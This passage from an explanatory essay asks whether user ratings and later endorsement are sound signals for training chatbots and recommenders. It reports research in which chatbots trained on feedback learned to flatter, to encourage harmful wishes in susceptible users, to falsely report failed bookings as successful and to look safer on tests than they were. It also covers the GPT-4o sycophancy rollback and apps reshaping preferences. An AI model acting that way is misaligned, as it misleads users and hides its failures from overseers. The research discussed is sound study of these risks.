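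These studies also provide no direct evidence about impaired users, because none of the researchers selected participants for impairment. Kim and colleagues chose people whose statements and behaviour differed, which can happen to anyone. Ahmed and colleagues' participants had at most moderate symptoms on psychological questionnaires. Some people in the phone-limit experiment scored high on questions about addiction, and the treatments helped them more than they helped others. This suggests that a wish to cut down remains informative among heavy users who worry about their use. But a questionnaire score is not a diagnosis or a test of capacity.

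Daniel could differ from these people in two ways. He might sincerely plan to stop after losing £20 but keep gambling every night, so his plans would show what he wants but not what he will do. His addiction might also influence his later judgement, as it may for Frankfurt's willing addict, so that the next morning he is glad he gambled even though he lost his rent money. To find out how often either happens, researchers would have to recruit people with gambling disorder and compare what they say before, during and after a session, and again after some weeks without gambling.

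## User ratings as a training signal for chatbots

A thumbs-up for a chatbot's answer is as deliberate as a stated preference, but users give it during the conversation, when they may be angry, lonely or in the middle of gambling. The answer itself may also have influenced their judgement.

Suppose Daniel has lost £300 gambling and, at one in the morning, asks a chatbot whether to deposit another £200 to win it back. The chatbot could tell him that his losses don't improve his odds, or that his luck is about to turn. If he gives the second answer a thumbs-up, he may mean that it was kind, that it was correct, or that it was what he hoped to hear. If he means that it was correct, he is rating it highly because it misled him.

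When Ruth gave a slot-machine clip a thumbs-up, her app could use the rating only to choose among finished videos. A chatbot company, however, can use ratings to change what its chatbot writes, so training may find any style of answer that wins approval, including styles nobody at the company had thought of.

### From a thumbs-up to a changed chatbot

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is trained. Developers take a model that has learned from a large body of text and train it to imitate good answers. They then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model answers a prompt, reward signals score the answer, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. Separate signals may measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The developers choose how much each signal counts.

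Users can't rate every answer the model produces in training, so developers often use a learned reward function, called a *preference model*, to predict which answers people would prefer.

Which option scores higher can depend on the weights, as in Ruth's feed. Suppose a company scores the two possible answers to Daniel on quality and on how likely he is to approve. The candid answer gets 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and the encouraging one gets 0.6 and 0.9.

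| Weight on quality | Weight on approval | Candid answer | Encouraging answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Moving a tenth of the weight from quality to approval is enough to make the encouraging answer score higher. Daniel shares the model with other users, so training on his rating can also change what it writes to anyone who sends a similar message.

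### When simulated users reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when developers train a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

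They tried four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot did after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for something harmful they already wanted to do | Encouraged them |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | Claimed the booking had worked, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice about a risky new activity, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | Left out the drawbacks, so more users tried it |
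| Political questions | Agreement | Agreed strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Every simulated user in these first tests rewarded it, which is unrealistic for therapy-style conversations because many real people would value a difficult truth. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy-style tests with varying shares of susceptible users. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the information it had about them. It encouraged their harmful wishes while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

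An example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose 98 out of 100 users approve of candid answers 70% of the time and encouraging answers 30% of the time. The other two approve of candid answers 30% of the time and encouraging answers 90% of the time.

| How the chatbot answers | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Candidly to everyone | 69.2% |
| Encouragingly to everyone | 31.2% |
| Encouragingly to the susceptible two, candidly to the rest | 70.4% |

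Training for approval favours the last approach, although it gains only 1.2 percentage points. A company that looked at only the average would see slightly happier users and no sign of a problem.

Giving less weight to the ratings of susceptible users wouldn't solve this. Halving the weight would reduce the gain from targeting them to about 0.6 points, but the gain would remain positive. The chatbot can treat the two groups differently, so it loses no approval from the other 98 users by encouraging the two susceptible ones. The company would have to ignore the susceptible users' approval completely or add another signal strong enough to outweigh it.

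The remedies Williams and colleagues tried had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-style conversations, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Having another language model filter out bad conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

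The experiment doesn't show how many real people give ratings like these. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, and they acknowledge that the risky-activity setting in particular is unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, but didn't train any model on ratings from real users. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users would rate answers this way. That is plausible, but a chatbot would also need some way to recognise those users, and in the simulation it was given a description of each user. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might have enough information to recognise them.

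The settings also give different reasons for discounting ratings. In the booking setting, users can't see that the tool has failed, so anyone might approve of the false report. A designer can therefore discount the rating without questioning anyone's judgement. In the therapy setting, the problem depends on who gives the rating. But a company that tried to identify susceptible users would need much the same information that the chatbot used to target them.

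### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the new version was too *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered and agreed with people when it shouldn't have. OpenAI said the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

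The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Daniel's two answers illustrate the same kind of problem, since a modest shift in weight was enough to favour the encouraging one.

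User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users, with favourable results. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because users seemed to like the model. It later called this the wrong decision. If users rate flattery highly, a flattering model will probably pass a test that relies on ratings, so the test can't provide an independent check.

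It is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI describes them as one of several changes that may have contributed. Fortune (2025) reports a hacker's claim that ChatGPT had hidden instructions to match the user's tone and "vibe". If this is true, some of the sycophancy came from the instructions rather than the training. OpenAI did try editing those instructions before it restored the older model.

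Even without the new signal, training would still have included users' immediate reactions. A *Wall Street Journal* report, quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, attributes much of GPT-4o's popularity to training on users' choices between pairs of answers.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its shorter statement about the withdrawal, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether this helps depends on how the company measures long-term satisfaction. The Decoder, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of ChatGPT's success. People may return to a chatbot because it agrees with them, not only because it helps them.

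The episode supports discounting ratings in general when they reward agreement. OpenAI could conclude that approval was a worse guide to a good answer than it had assumed without deciding that any particular user was impaired. It could also still let users choose a friendlier tone for themselves.

### What people approve of in real conversations

Real conversations can show whether people approve of answers that may mislead them. The largest study of this kind so far is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and two other institutions. It calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

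A conversation rarely shows someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. They rated three forms of it as absent, mild, moderate or severe.

| Form | A moderate case | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Distorting beliefs | The chatbot validates a questionable belief | The chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information |
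| Distorting value judgements | The user regularly asks it what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to it |
| Distorting actions | The user delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions in different areas of life |

They also looked for four conditions that might increase the risk: treating the chatbot as an authority, becoming attached to it, depending on it, and being vulnerable, for instance during a crisis. None of these counts as disempowerment by itself, since a patient, for example, may reasonably treat a doctor as an authority.

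The researchers used Claude models to rate about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Each form of severe disempowerment potential appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The most common was severe distortion of beliefs, at 0.076%. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

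These figures are approximate. The researchers found that more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of people's ratings. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a severe rating counts as agreeing with a moderate one.

Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

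The researchers give two reasons for caution. First, users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer at the same point. Suppose that 80% of people approve when a chatbot tells them their partner is a narcissist, and the average approval rate is 75%. The same people might have approved 85% of the time if the chatbot had helped them think through what they wanted. Second, people who ask for personal advice may rate more generously, which could explain the difference. The researchers found the same pattern in every subject area, so the choice of subject is less likely to explain it, but generous raters could still be more common in the flagged conversations within each subject.

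They also caution that some people may want to defer. Someone who hates writing difficult emails may be glad to send one that Claude wrote and have no reason to regret it. This is more of a problem for two of the forms, values and actions, because a conversation is defined as risky for them partly on the basis that the user keeps asking for verdicts or instructions. People unsurprisingly approve when they get what they asked for, and this doesn't show that their approval is mistaken.

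The evidence is stronger for distorted beliefs. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as users acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had validated. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs still received above-average approval. Approval was much lower than average when users had acted against their values, though this is partly because the researchers often identified these cases by expressions of regret. Users who regret sending a message can report that something went wrong, but those who have come to believe a false accusation may be grateful for the answer that persuaded them.

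A rating based on a false belief fails the test that Bernheim and Rangel use for choices, because the user misperceived what they were judging. A designer could check the facts and exclude the rating without first deciding that the user was impaired or that gratitude towards a chatbot is unhealthy. But the designer would need to know that the belief was false. Such beliefs are commonly about what somebody else is thinking, which a chatbot often can't know.

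### Whether a preference model corrects the problem

Companies usually train chatbots on a preference model's predictions, not on raw ratings alone, so the bias in thumbs-up ratings may not reach the chatbot unchanged. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, for example by asking the chatbot what to do, and collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used *best-of-N sampling*, which takes N answers and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. A larger N selects more strongly for high-scoring answers, so disempowering answers would become more common as N increased if the preference model scored them higher than other answers, and rarer if it scored them lower.

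The preference model sometimes chose a disempowering answer when a better one was available, but it didn't favour such answers overall. So it didn't seem to pick up much of the preference for them that raw thumbs-ups suggest, but it didn't do much to correct the chatbot's existing behaviour either. Sharma and colleagues conclude that developers may need to explicitly reward support for people's own judgement.

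The researchers deliberately selected prompts likely to produce bad answers, so the test doesn't show how the preference model behaves in ordinary use. The Claude model that classified the answers also sometimes classified identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". If developers used its classifications to train a chatbot, the chatbot might learn to add the phrase without changing the advice.

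### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

Sharma and colleagues couldn't know how the same people would have reacted to a different chatbot. A randomised trial can show this for groups, because it assigns each person a chatbot at random. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran two such trials in Britain, with 3,534 adults in total, for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025).

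They varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user. A more *relationship-seeking* version joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed personal interest in the user. To control this precisely, the researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to such behaviour. They called this direction a *steering vector*, v, and added a multiple of it as the model processed text:

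new activity = original activity + λ × v

They set λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Positive values made the chatbot warmer, and negative values made it more formal and distant. They estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their chatbot at λ = 0.28.

In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether each person discussed personal and emotional topics or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In the second trial, 1,506 people had only one session and answered further questions about a month later.

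The table shows average differences in the main trial, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm rather than distant chatbot | Emotional rather than political topics |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging it was | +7.4 | +0.6 (could be chance) |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on it | +2.7 | +8.6 |
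| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |

People who had the warm versions were also 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended. But warmth had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health after four weeks. It slightly improved their mood after each conversation, but this benefit faded. Those who discussed emotional topics ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues think the emotional conversations may have replaced something better for them rather than harmed them directly.

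Appeal and attachment were both highest with the moderately warm version (λ = 0.5), and the warmest version put some people off.

Ratings from the first conversation exaggerated the lasting appeal of warmth. People at first found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the distant ones more than they had at first. A company that chose between chatbots on the basis of first conversations would estimate the advantage of warmth at almost three times its later size. In this experiment, a designer could correct the estimate by reducing it by 62%. That figure may not apply to other chatbots, or to people who choose when to talk and aren't paid to do so.

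The pattern was different for judgements of helpfulness. Warmth didn't raise them at the start, and the comparison between warm and distant versions stayed much the same throughout the month. This suggests that designers could avoid some of the problem by asking users whether an answer helped as well as whether they liked it. A thumbs-up doesn't separate the two. But users can also misjudge helpfulness, as when Daniel thinks a false claim about his luck was useful.

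### Whether wanting and liking came apart

In Kirk and colleagues' study, people found the warm versions less engaging as the month went on, but became sadder about the end of each week's conversations and finished the month more inclined to seek AI companionship. Using Robinson and Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking, the researchers say that the two had separated, as they can in addiction.

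To see how common this was, the researchers classified people by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness when conversations ended rose or fell over the month. Both rose in 45.2% of people and fell in 18.1%. Another 13.8% came to like the chatbot more without becoming sadder. The remaining 23% liked it less but became sadder, which the researchers regard as a sign of developing dependency.

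Warmth made this last pattern more common. Roughly 25% of people who had a warm version of the chatbot showed it, compared with roughly 21% of those who had a distant one, or about one more person in every 23. With warm versions and emotional topics, there was one more case for every 11 people than with distant versions and political topics. But most of the people who showed the pattern with a warm version would probably have shown it with a distant one.

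This also may not have been wanting in Robinson and Berridge's sense of a pull that can grow without any pleasure. Kirk and colleagues measured it by asking people whether they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. People can be sad to lose something they value, and much of the increase came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access. The classification also depends on whether each measure rose or fell, not by how much. People still liked the warm versions at the end, and found them more engaging than the distant ones.

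The researchers also ran a test that didn't rely on self-reported feelings. At the end of the study, people could leave immediately or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. Those who did were sadder than those who left. But people who had used warm versions weren't clearly more likely to say goodbye than those who had used distant ones. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of use as after a single session, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between the two trials, so something other than longer use could explain the difference.

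The trials show that a chatbot's warmth can increase people's interest in AI companionship without measurably improving their well-being. A company that treated return visits as proof of long-term satisfaction could therefore wrongly conclude that its chatbot was good for people. But the results don't justify treating the users as impaired. They were ordinary adults, and their attachment doesn't show that they couldn't understand or weigh what they were doing.

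### Discounting the rating, the rater or the conversation

In response to this evidence, a company could try to protect vulnerable users by giving their ratings less weight, but a lasting label could discount sound judgments. Sharma and colleagues identified vulnerability from single conversations, and someone in crisis on Monday may be a good judge of a recipe on Thursday. A lasting label would be a mistake in the legal test of capacity for the same reason.

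Ignoring these users' ratings would also discard their complaints. If Daniel gives a thumbs-down to a chatbot that urges him to keep gambling, the company needs to know. Discounting only his approval would keep that complaint, but thumbs-downs can mislead too. OpenAI says they usually mean something went wrong, yet users in the simulated bookings gave them to the chatbot for honestly reporting an error.

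Discounting by type of conversation is easier to justify. In the Claude conversations, relationship advice was at least eight times as likely to be flagged as software help, and a programmer can usually find out whether the code works. A company could rely on thumbs-ups for code and use them much less for personal advice. But about 92% of the conversations about relationships and lifestyle were not flagged, so a heavy discount would throw away many ratings that may be sound. To keep more of those ratings, the company could have independent reviewers check a sample of highly rated answers about relationships, and discount only approval of false or overconfident claims.

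How much to discount ratings may also change over time. The share of rated Claude conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause, but one possibility they suggest is that better models made fewer basic errors, so fewer people complained about them and personal conversations made up more of the feedback. If so, ratings could become a worse training signal without any decline in individual users' judgment.

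Some users do more than rate a chatbot's responses. Fortune (2026) reports that a small group begged OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, not to shut down GPT-4o. One wrote that other models could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. Kirk and colleagues' results give some reason to suspect that the chatbot's warmth helped produce such attachments. But people also become attached to friends and places by spending time with them, and we don't usually conclude from this that they can't judge what they value.

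According to Fortune, OpenAI took account of requests for GPT-4o's warmth when developing later models and let users choose a friendlier style. A company can grant such a request without using the same people's ratings to make the chatbot warmer for everyone. It would still need to monitor how the setting affects the people who choose it, because the moderate warmth that people in the trials liked best also produced the most attachment.

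## Choosing between a person's earlier, present and later judgements

On Monday, Ruth sets a lock that closes her video app at eleven every night for a month. At half past eleven on Friday she types "unlock it, I've changed my mind". On Saturday morning she may be glad or annoyed that the app stayed closed. All three judgements are explicit statements about the same lock, so this conflict isn't between her words and her behaviour.

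One rule is to follow the user's latest statement. The lock would then never do anything, because it matters only on nights when Ruth wants the app open. The rule would also let a company influence the answer by choosing when to ask. Ruth would probably answer a question about the lock differently at half past eleven at night than at noon.

Following the calmest statement doesn't work either, because calm people can be badly informed. Suppose Ruth learns on Friday evening that her brother has reached the final of a poker tournament, which is streaming until one in the morning. She is excited when she asks to unlock the app, but she knows something she didn't know when she set the lock on Monday. Two calm statements can also disagree. If she says over breakfast on Saturday that eleven is too early, she may be just as calm as she was on Monday.

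### Consenting in advance to treatment one will refuse

Psychiatrists face a much more serious version of this conflict. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) defines a self-binding directive as one that lets someone consent in advance to involuntary hospital admission and treatment during a future mental health crisis. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the Greek hero who told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas.

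Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, explain why someone might want an advance directive for treatment. A person who knows that her next period of mania will almost certainly do her enormous damage may prefer to let people she trusts enforce treatment, even though this could be traumatic. She writes the directive while she is well. If she refuses treatment during a later episode, clinicians assess whether she still has the capacity to decide. Under the most widely accepted version, they follow the directive only if she has lost that capacity.

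This condition is hard to apply early in an episode, when a directive prevents the most harm but it may be unclear whether the person has lost capacity. Some researchers have therefore proposed other triggers, such as the risk of harm or a conflict with the person's long-term values. One proposal would enforce the directive even if the person still has capacity.

In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021), Gergel, Das and colleagues analysed survey responses from 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. The charity Bipolar UK had emailed the survey to 20,134 people in 2017. Of these 932 respondents, 77% thought it was a good idea for people to be able to ask others to respect their care plan even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode of illness. About 10% thought it was a bad idea.

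The researchers also analysed 565 written explanations. Of the 463 people who supported the idea, 89% said that illness distorted their thinking. Many said they made decisions in a distinctly different way from usual, and some said they became a different person. Supporters were also somewhat more likely than opponents to have experienced involuntary detention (36% against 25%), so they weren't simply unaware of what they might be agreeing to.

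The 77% is still a poor estimate of how many people would sign a directive. Only 5.6% of the mailing list completed the survey, and that figure includes carers. The question opened with the statement that some people thought the idea was good, and it didn't mention forced treatment or loss of capacity. The written reasons are better evidence, because they show that many people with repeated experience of severe illness trust their earlier judgement over the one they expect to make when ill.

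Opponents of the directives worried that a person's later judgement might be the right one. One person said they might change their mind and forget to update the plan. Another enjoyed being manic, felt productive, and did the most harmful things when depressed. This person expected a psychiatrist to press for treatment of both states, and if they signed a directive under that pressure, it would enforce the psychiatrist's view of mania.

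Requiring a loss of capacity before the document takes effect protects someone who changes her mind and refuses treatment while she still has capacity. But if she changes her mind in March, leaves the document as it was and loses capacity in June, clinicians would enforce a judgement she had already abandoned. Regular review dates would make this less likely.

The same condition would make Ruth's lock almost useless, since wanting another hour of videos doesn't suggest that she lacks capacity. But closing an app imposes far less on someone than forcing treatment on them, so the lock may not need such a strict condition. Changes to the lock could take effect the next day, as in the phone-limit experiment. If Ruth thought it over and changed her mind on Friday, she could use the app from Saturday. If she only had a passing urge, she would miss one night of videos. She would still miss her brother's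 final unless the lock also allowed a few exceptions.

### A restriction that users can leave at any time

A milder kind of software commitment hides temptations but lets people bring them back whenever they like. Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *SwitchTube* with 46 Americans who wanted to change how they used YouTube. They recruited these participants from their survey of 606 YouTube users. In that survey, 37% of the goals people mentioned were about spending less time and 51% were about watching different kinds of video, which an ordinary time limit does nothing to help with.

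Participants used three versions of a YouTube app, each for a week. *Explore* opened with recommendations and played another video automatically. *Focus* opened with a search bar, hid recommendations unless people turned them on, and had no autoplay. *Switch* let people move between the two. After sessions, the app asked them to rate their experience from 1 to 7. The table shows the median of participants' average ratings.

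| Rating | Explore | Focus | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in control | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Support for personal goals | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |

Switch clearly did better than Explore on all three measures. Its only clear advantage over Focus was in satisfaction, and the differences on the other two measures could be due to chance.

Participants could leave the restricted mode, Focus, immediately and without penalty, and they switched modes a median of 8.5 times during the week. Many of these switches weren't lapses. Some people searched for a particular video in Focus and then opened Explore to find related ones. Others used Focus for learning and Explore for entertainment. It would have been wrong for a system to treat every exit from Focus as a failure of self-control.

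The experiment probably understates how tempting a real feed is, because Explore's recommendations weren't personalised. Explore also gave people worse search results, because the researchers had the app add "viral" to every search. Everyone used Switch last, so two weeks of practice may have raised its ratings. People answered the app's questions as soon as they left, so their answers don't show what they thought the next morning.

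A free switch may be enough for Ruth if her main problem is that the app opens with a slot-machine clip, but it would help Daniel little on a night when he has decided not to gamble and looks for the game anyway.

### Contentment with what is available

In these examples, the software receives a person's judgements but does little to change them. A feed that someone uses every night could also change what she wants, and she might then sincerely approve of the feed.

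In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political philosopher Jon Elster describes *adaptive* preferences, which shift to fit what is available through a process that the person neither chooses nor notices. The title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster contrasts this process with deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended, and with learning what an option is like by trying it. A preference that comes from learning should usually survive when the options change, but the fox may want the grapes again once he can reach them.

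A feed influences which options seem available. If Ruth's app stopped showing her bicycle-repair videos, she might conclude that she had never cared much about them. If it showed her gambling clips every night until she liked them, the process would be slightly different, because she would be learning to value what she keeps receiving rather than dismissing what she can't have. Elster's concern applies to both cases, since she ends up content with what the app supplies but might have wanted something else if the options had been different.

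### What alignment means when preferences change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of this problem. Most models of reward learning give a person one fixed reward function. Theirs allows the reward function to vary with θ (theta), the person's *cognitive state*, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. A system's action a can change both the situation s and the cognitive state:

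(s, θ, a) → (s(next), θ(next))

The change can be partly random, so Ruth may value the same evening differently now than she will after using the app.

In one of their examples, a system can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist. He hates the idea beforehand but welcomes the material afterwards. A similar example, with invented numbers, involves Ruth. Each evening, the app either shows her gambling clips or follows her request for less gambling content. One evening of clips makes her like them, and one evening without them restores her original view.

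| What the app does that evening | Value by Ruth's original view | Value by her changed view |
|---|---|---|
| Shows gambling clips | −4 | +3 |
| Follows her request | +1 | +1 |

Suppose the app scores each evening by the view Ruth holds when it begins, and tries to maximise the total over ten evenings. Following her request gives 10 × 1 = 10. Showing clips every night leaves her unhappy on the first evening and content on the other nine, which gives −4 + 9 × 3 = 23. The app therefore shows the clips and changes her view.

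The result depends on how far ahead the app plans. Over three evenings, the clips give −4 + 2 × 3 = 2 and following her request gives 3, so the app doesn't change her view. Over four, the clips score higher, 5 to 4. But a short horizon isn't always safer. Carroll and colleagues also describe clickbait, which people enjoy at first but which makes them trust the recommendations less. A system that plans only one step ahead keeps choosing clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can account for the later loss of trust.

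The paper compares eight definitions of alignment. In Ruth's case, following her request counts as the inaction policy, which is what would happen if the app didn't try to influence her.

| Definition | Whose judgement counts | What Ruth's app does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers on each evening | Shows the clips | It rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Hers at the end, applied to every evening | Shows the clips | It ignores what she wanted before the change |
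| Initial reward | Hers at the start, applied to every evening | Follows her request | It can prevent her from changing her mind for good reasons |
| Natural-shifts reward | The views she would have held without the app's influence | Follows her request | It doesn't aim to help her develop better views than these |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers on each evening, but the app may not alter how her views develop | Follows her request | It forbids teaching that would change what she wants |
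| Myopic reward | Hers now, ignoring the future | Follows her request | It can favour clickbait, and it rules out useful long-term plans |
| Privileged reward | The one view that designers consider correct | Depends on the view they choose | They have to justify the choice |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every view she could come to hold | Follows her request | A single dissenting view can block a useful change |

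Relying only on later endorsement is close to the final-reward definition. It would favour the clips even if Ruth used the app for just one evening, because she would end up valuing that evening at 3 instead of 1. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on people's comparisons resembles this definition, since people judge answers after reading them, when the answers may already have persuaded them.

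Defining Ruth's interests by her idealised choice is a version of privileged reward. It avoids simply accepting the view that the app produced, but only if designers can say which tastes her informed self starts with, because knowing every relevant fact about gambling wouldn't necessarily remove a liking that the app had created. Lukes's standard, based on what people would choose independently of those with power over them, comes closer to addressing this problem.

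A system that follows a person's initial view can also change them, sometimes for the worse. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition would push him to become a poet and keep encouraging him after he wanted to stop.

The last definition in the table is the paper's most cautious proposal. It permits a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction under every view they could come to hold. This allows some influence, such as lessons the person would welcome both before and after taking them. But those views include any that the system could create by manipulation. If enough propaganda could make Ruth despise cycling, the definition could forbid a plan to show her more repair videos, even if she never sees any propaganda.

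We can't tell from the numbers alone whether a change is good. Suppose we replace the gambling clips with Portuguese lessons. Ruth finds the first evening tedious, at −4, and enjoys each later one, at +3. The mathematics is the same, but many people would now want the app to keep offering them. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own example, which seems sinister or benign depending on the story attached to it.

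The paper's examples are deliberately simple and assume that designers know every reward function and how each action changes it. The model also has no direct way to represent what a person thinks about their preferences changing. Ruth may dislike gambling clips and also want not to become someone who likes them. Frankfurt would treat that wish as important evidence, and the paper suggests adding such preferences to future models.

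### Discovering a preference or acquiring one

Several writers therefore propose examining how a preference came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. If someone's moral views develop as she thinks about more cases, developers could give her later answers more weight. If her answers vary at random, a method that tolerates noise would be better. To choose between these methods, developers need to know what caused the changes as well as the pattern of answers.

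Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that developers should govern how a system shapes people's preferences, not just satisfy the preferences people have now. They say that manipulation should be limited and that the resulting values should rest on sound information and be ones people endorse on reflection. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) similarly distinguishes satisfying a want that a system helped create from supporting a commitment that someone has made with good information and can revise. In Ruth's case, this would mean asking what else the app offered her and how easily she could have left.

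Kanwal and Tran acknowledge a difficulty with these proposals. People form preferences through interaction, and even the wording of a question can affect those preferences, so designers have no untouched set of preferences to protect. Measuring a system's influence requires comparing it with an alternative, such as a chronological feed, which also influences people.

Exposure can also reveal a taste that someone already had. In *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026) model a consumer who doesn't know her own preferences and estimates them from experience. She often consumes things in bundles, so she has to work out which part she enjoyed. More experience helps only if the bundles vary in the right way.

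Suppose Ruth watches a gambling clip and a comedy clip together every evening. She thinks the gambling clip is worth 4 to her and the comedy clip 2, but the true values are 1 and 5. She expects 6 from the pair and gets 6, so she could watch the same pairing for a year without discovering her mistake. If the app showed her a gambling clip alone, she would expect 4 and get 1, and she would start to correct her estimates.

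In this model, learning slows when bundles follow the most common combinations in past consumption and speeds up when they break up those combinations. This gives designers a reason to vary a feed before treating someone's viewing as an informed choice. A company with different aims could use the same result to keep people mistaken.

In the model, true preferences never change, whereas in the example with ten evenings, the app changes them. Ruth's growing fondness for gambling clips could fit either account. One test, based on Elster's contrast, is to give her several weeks of varied videos and see whether the fondness lasts. If it fades, it probably depended on the feed, but if it lasts, she may have either discovered a real taste or formed a habit that is slow to disappear.

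### Whether an endorsement counts when the system helped to produce it

Brown describes manipulation as covert influence on people's behaviour that they can't endorse on reflection. This definition covers a feed that keeps Ruth watching against her considered wishes. It might not cover a feed that also changed those wishes, because she might then approve of the result. A better test would be to tell her how her wishes changed and ask again, since people would withdraw some endorsements after hearing the explanation.

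Even so, knowing about an influence doesn't remove it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI adviser either did or didn't tailor its arguments to each person's circumstances. The recommendation and the evidence for it stayed the same. Tailoring raised the share of people who reconsidered their decision from 35% to 59% and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's advice. People noticed the personalisation and said it had influenced them more, but their ratings of the AI didn't detectably change. A company that monitored only ratings would have missed the effect. Tailored arguments can also help people see why advice applies to them, so the result doesn't show that the new decisions were worse.

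*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends asking people for a judgement when they receive an AI system's output and again after its consequences appear, because they may reinterpret what they first thought. But if Ruth uses the app every night in between, a longer delay gives it more time to influence her answer. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) predicts an extreme case in which people who depend on AI guidance experience the dependence as a preference. This prediction is theoretical, though a warm chatbot did increase people's interest in AI companionship in Kirk's trials.

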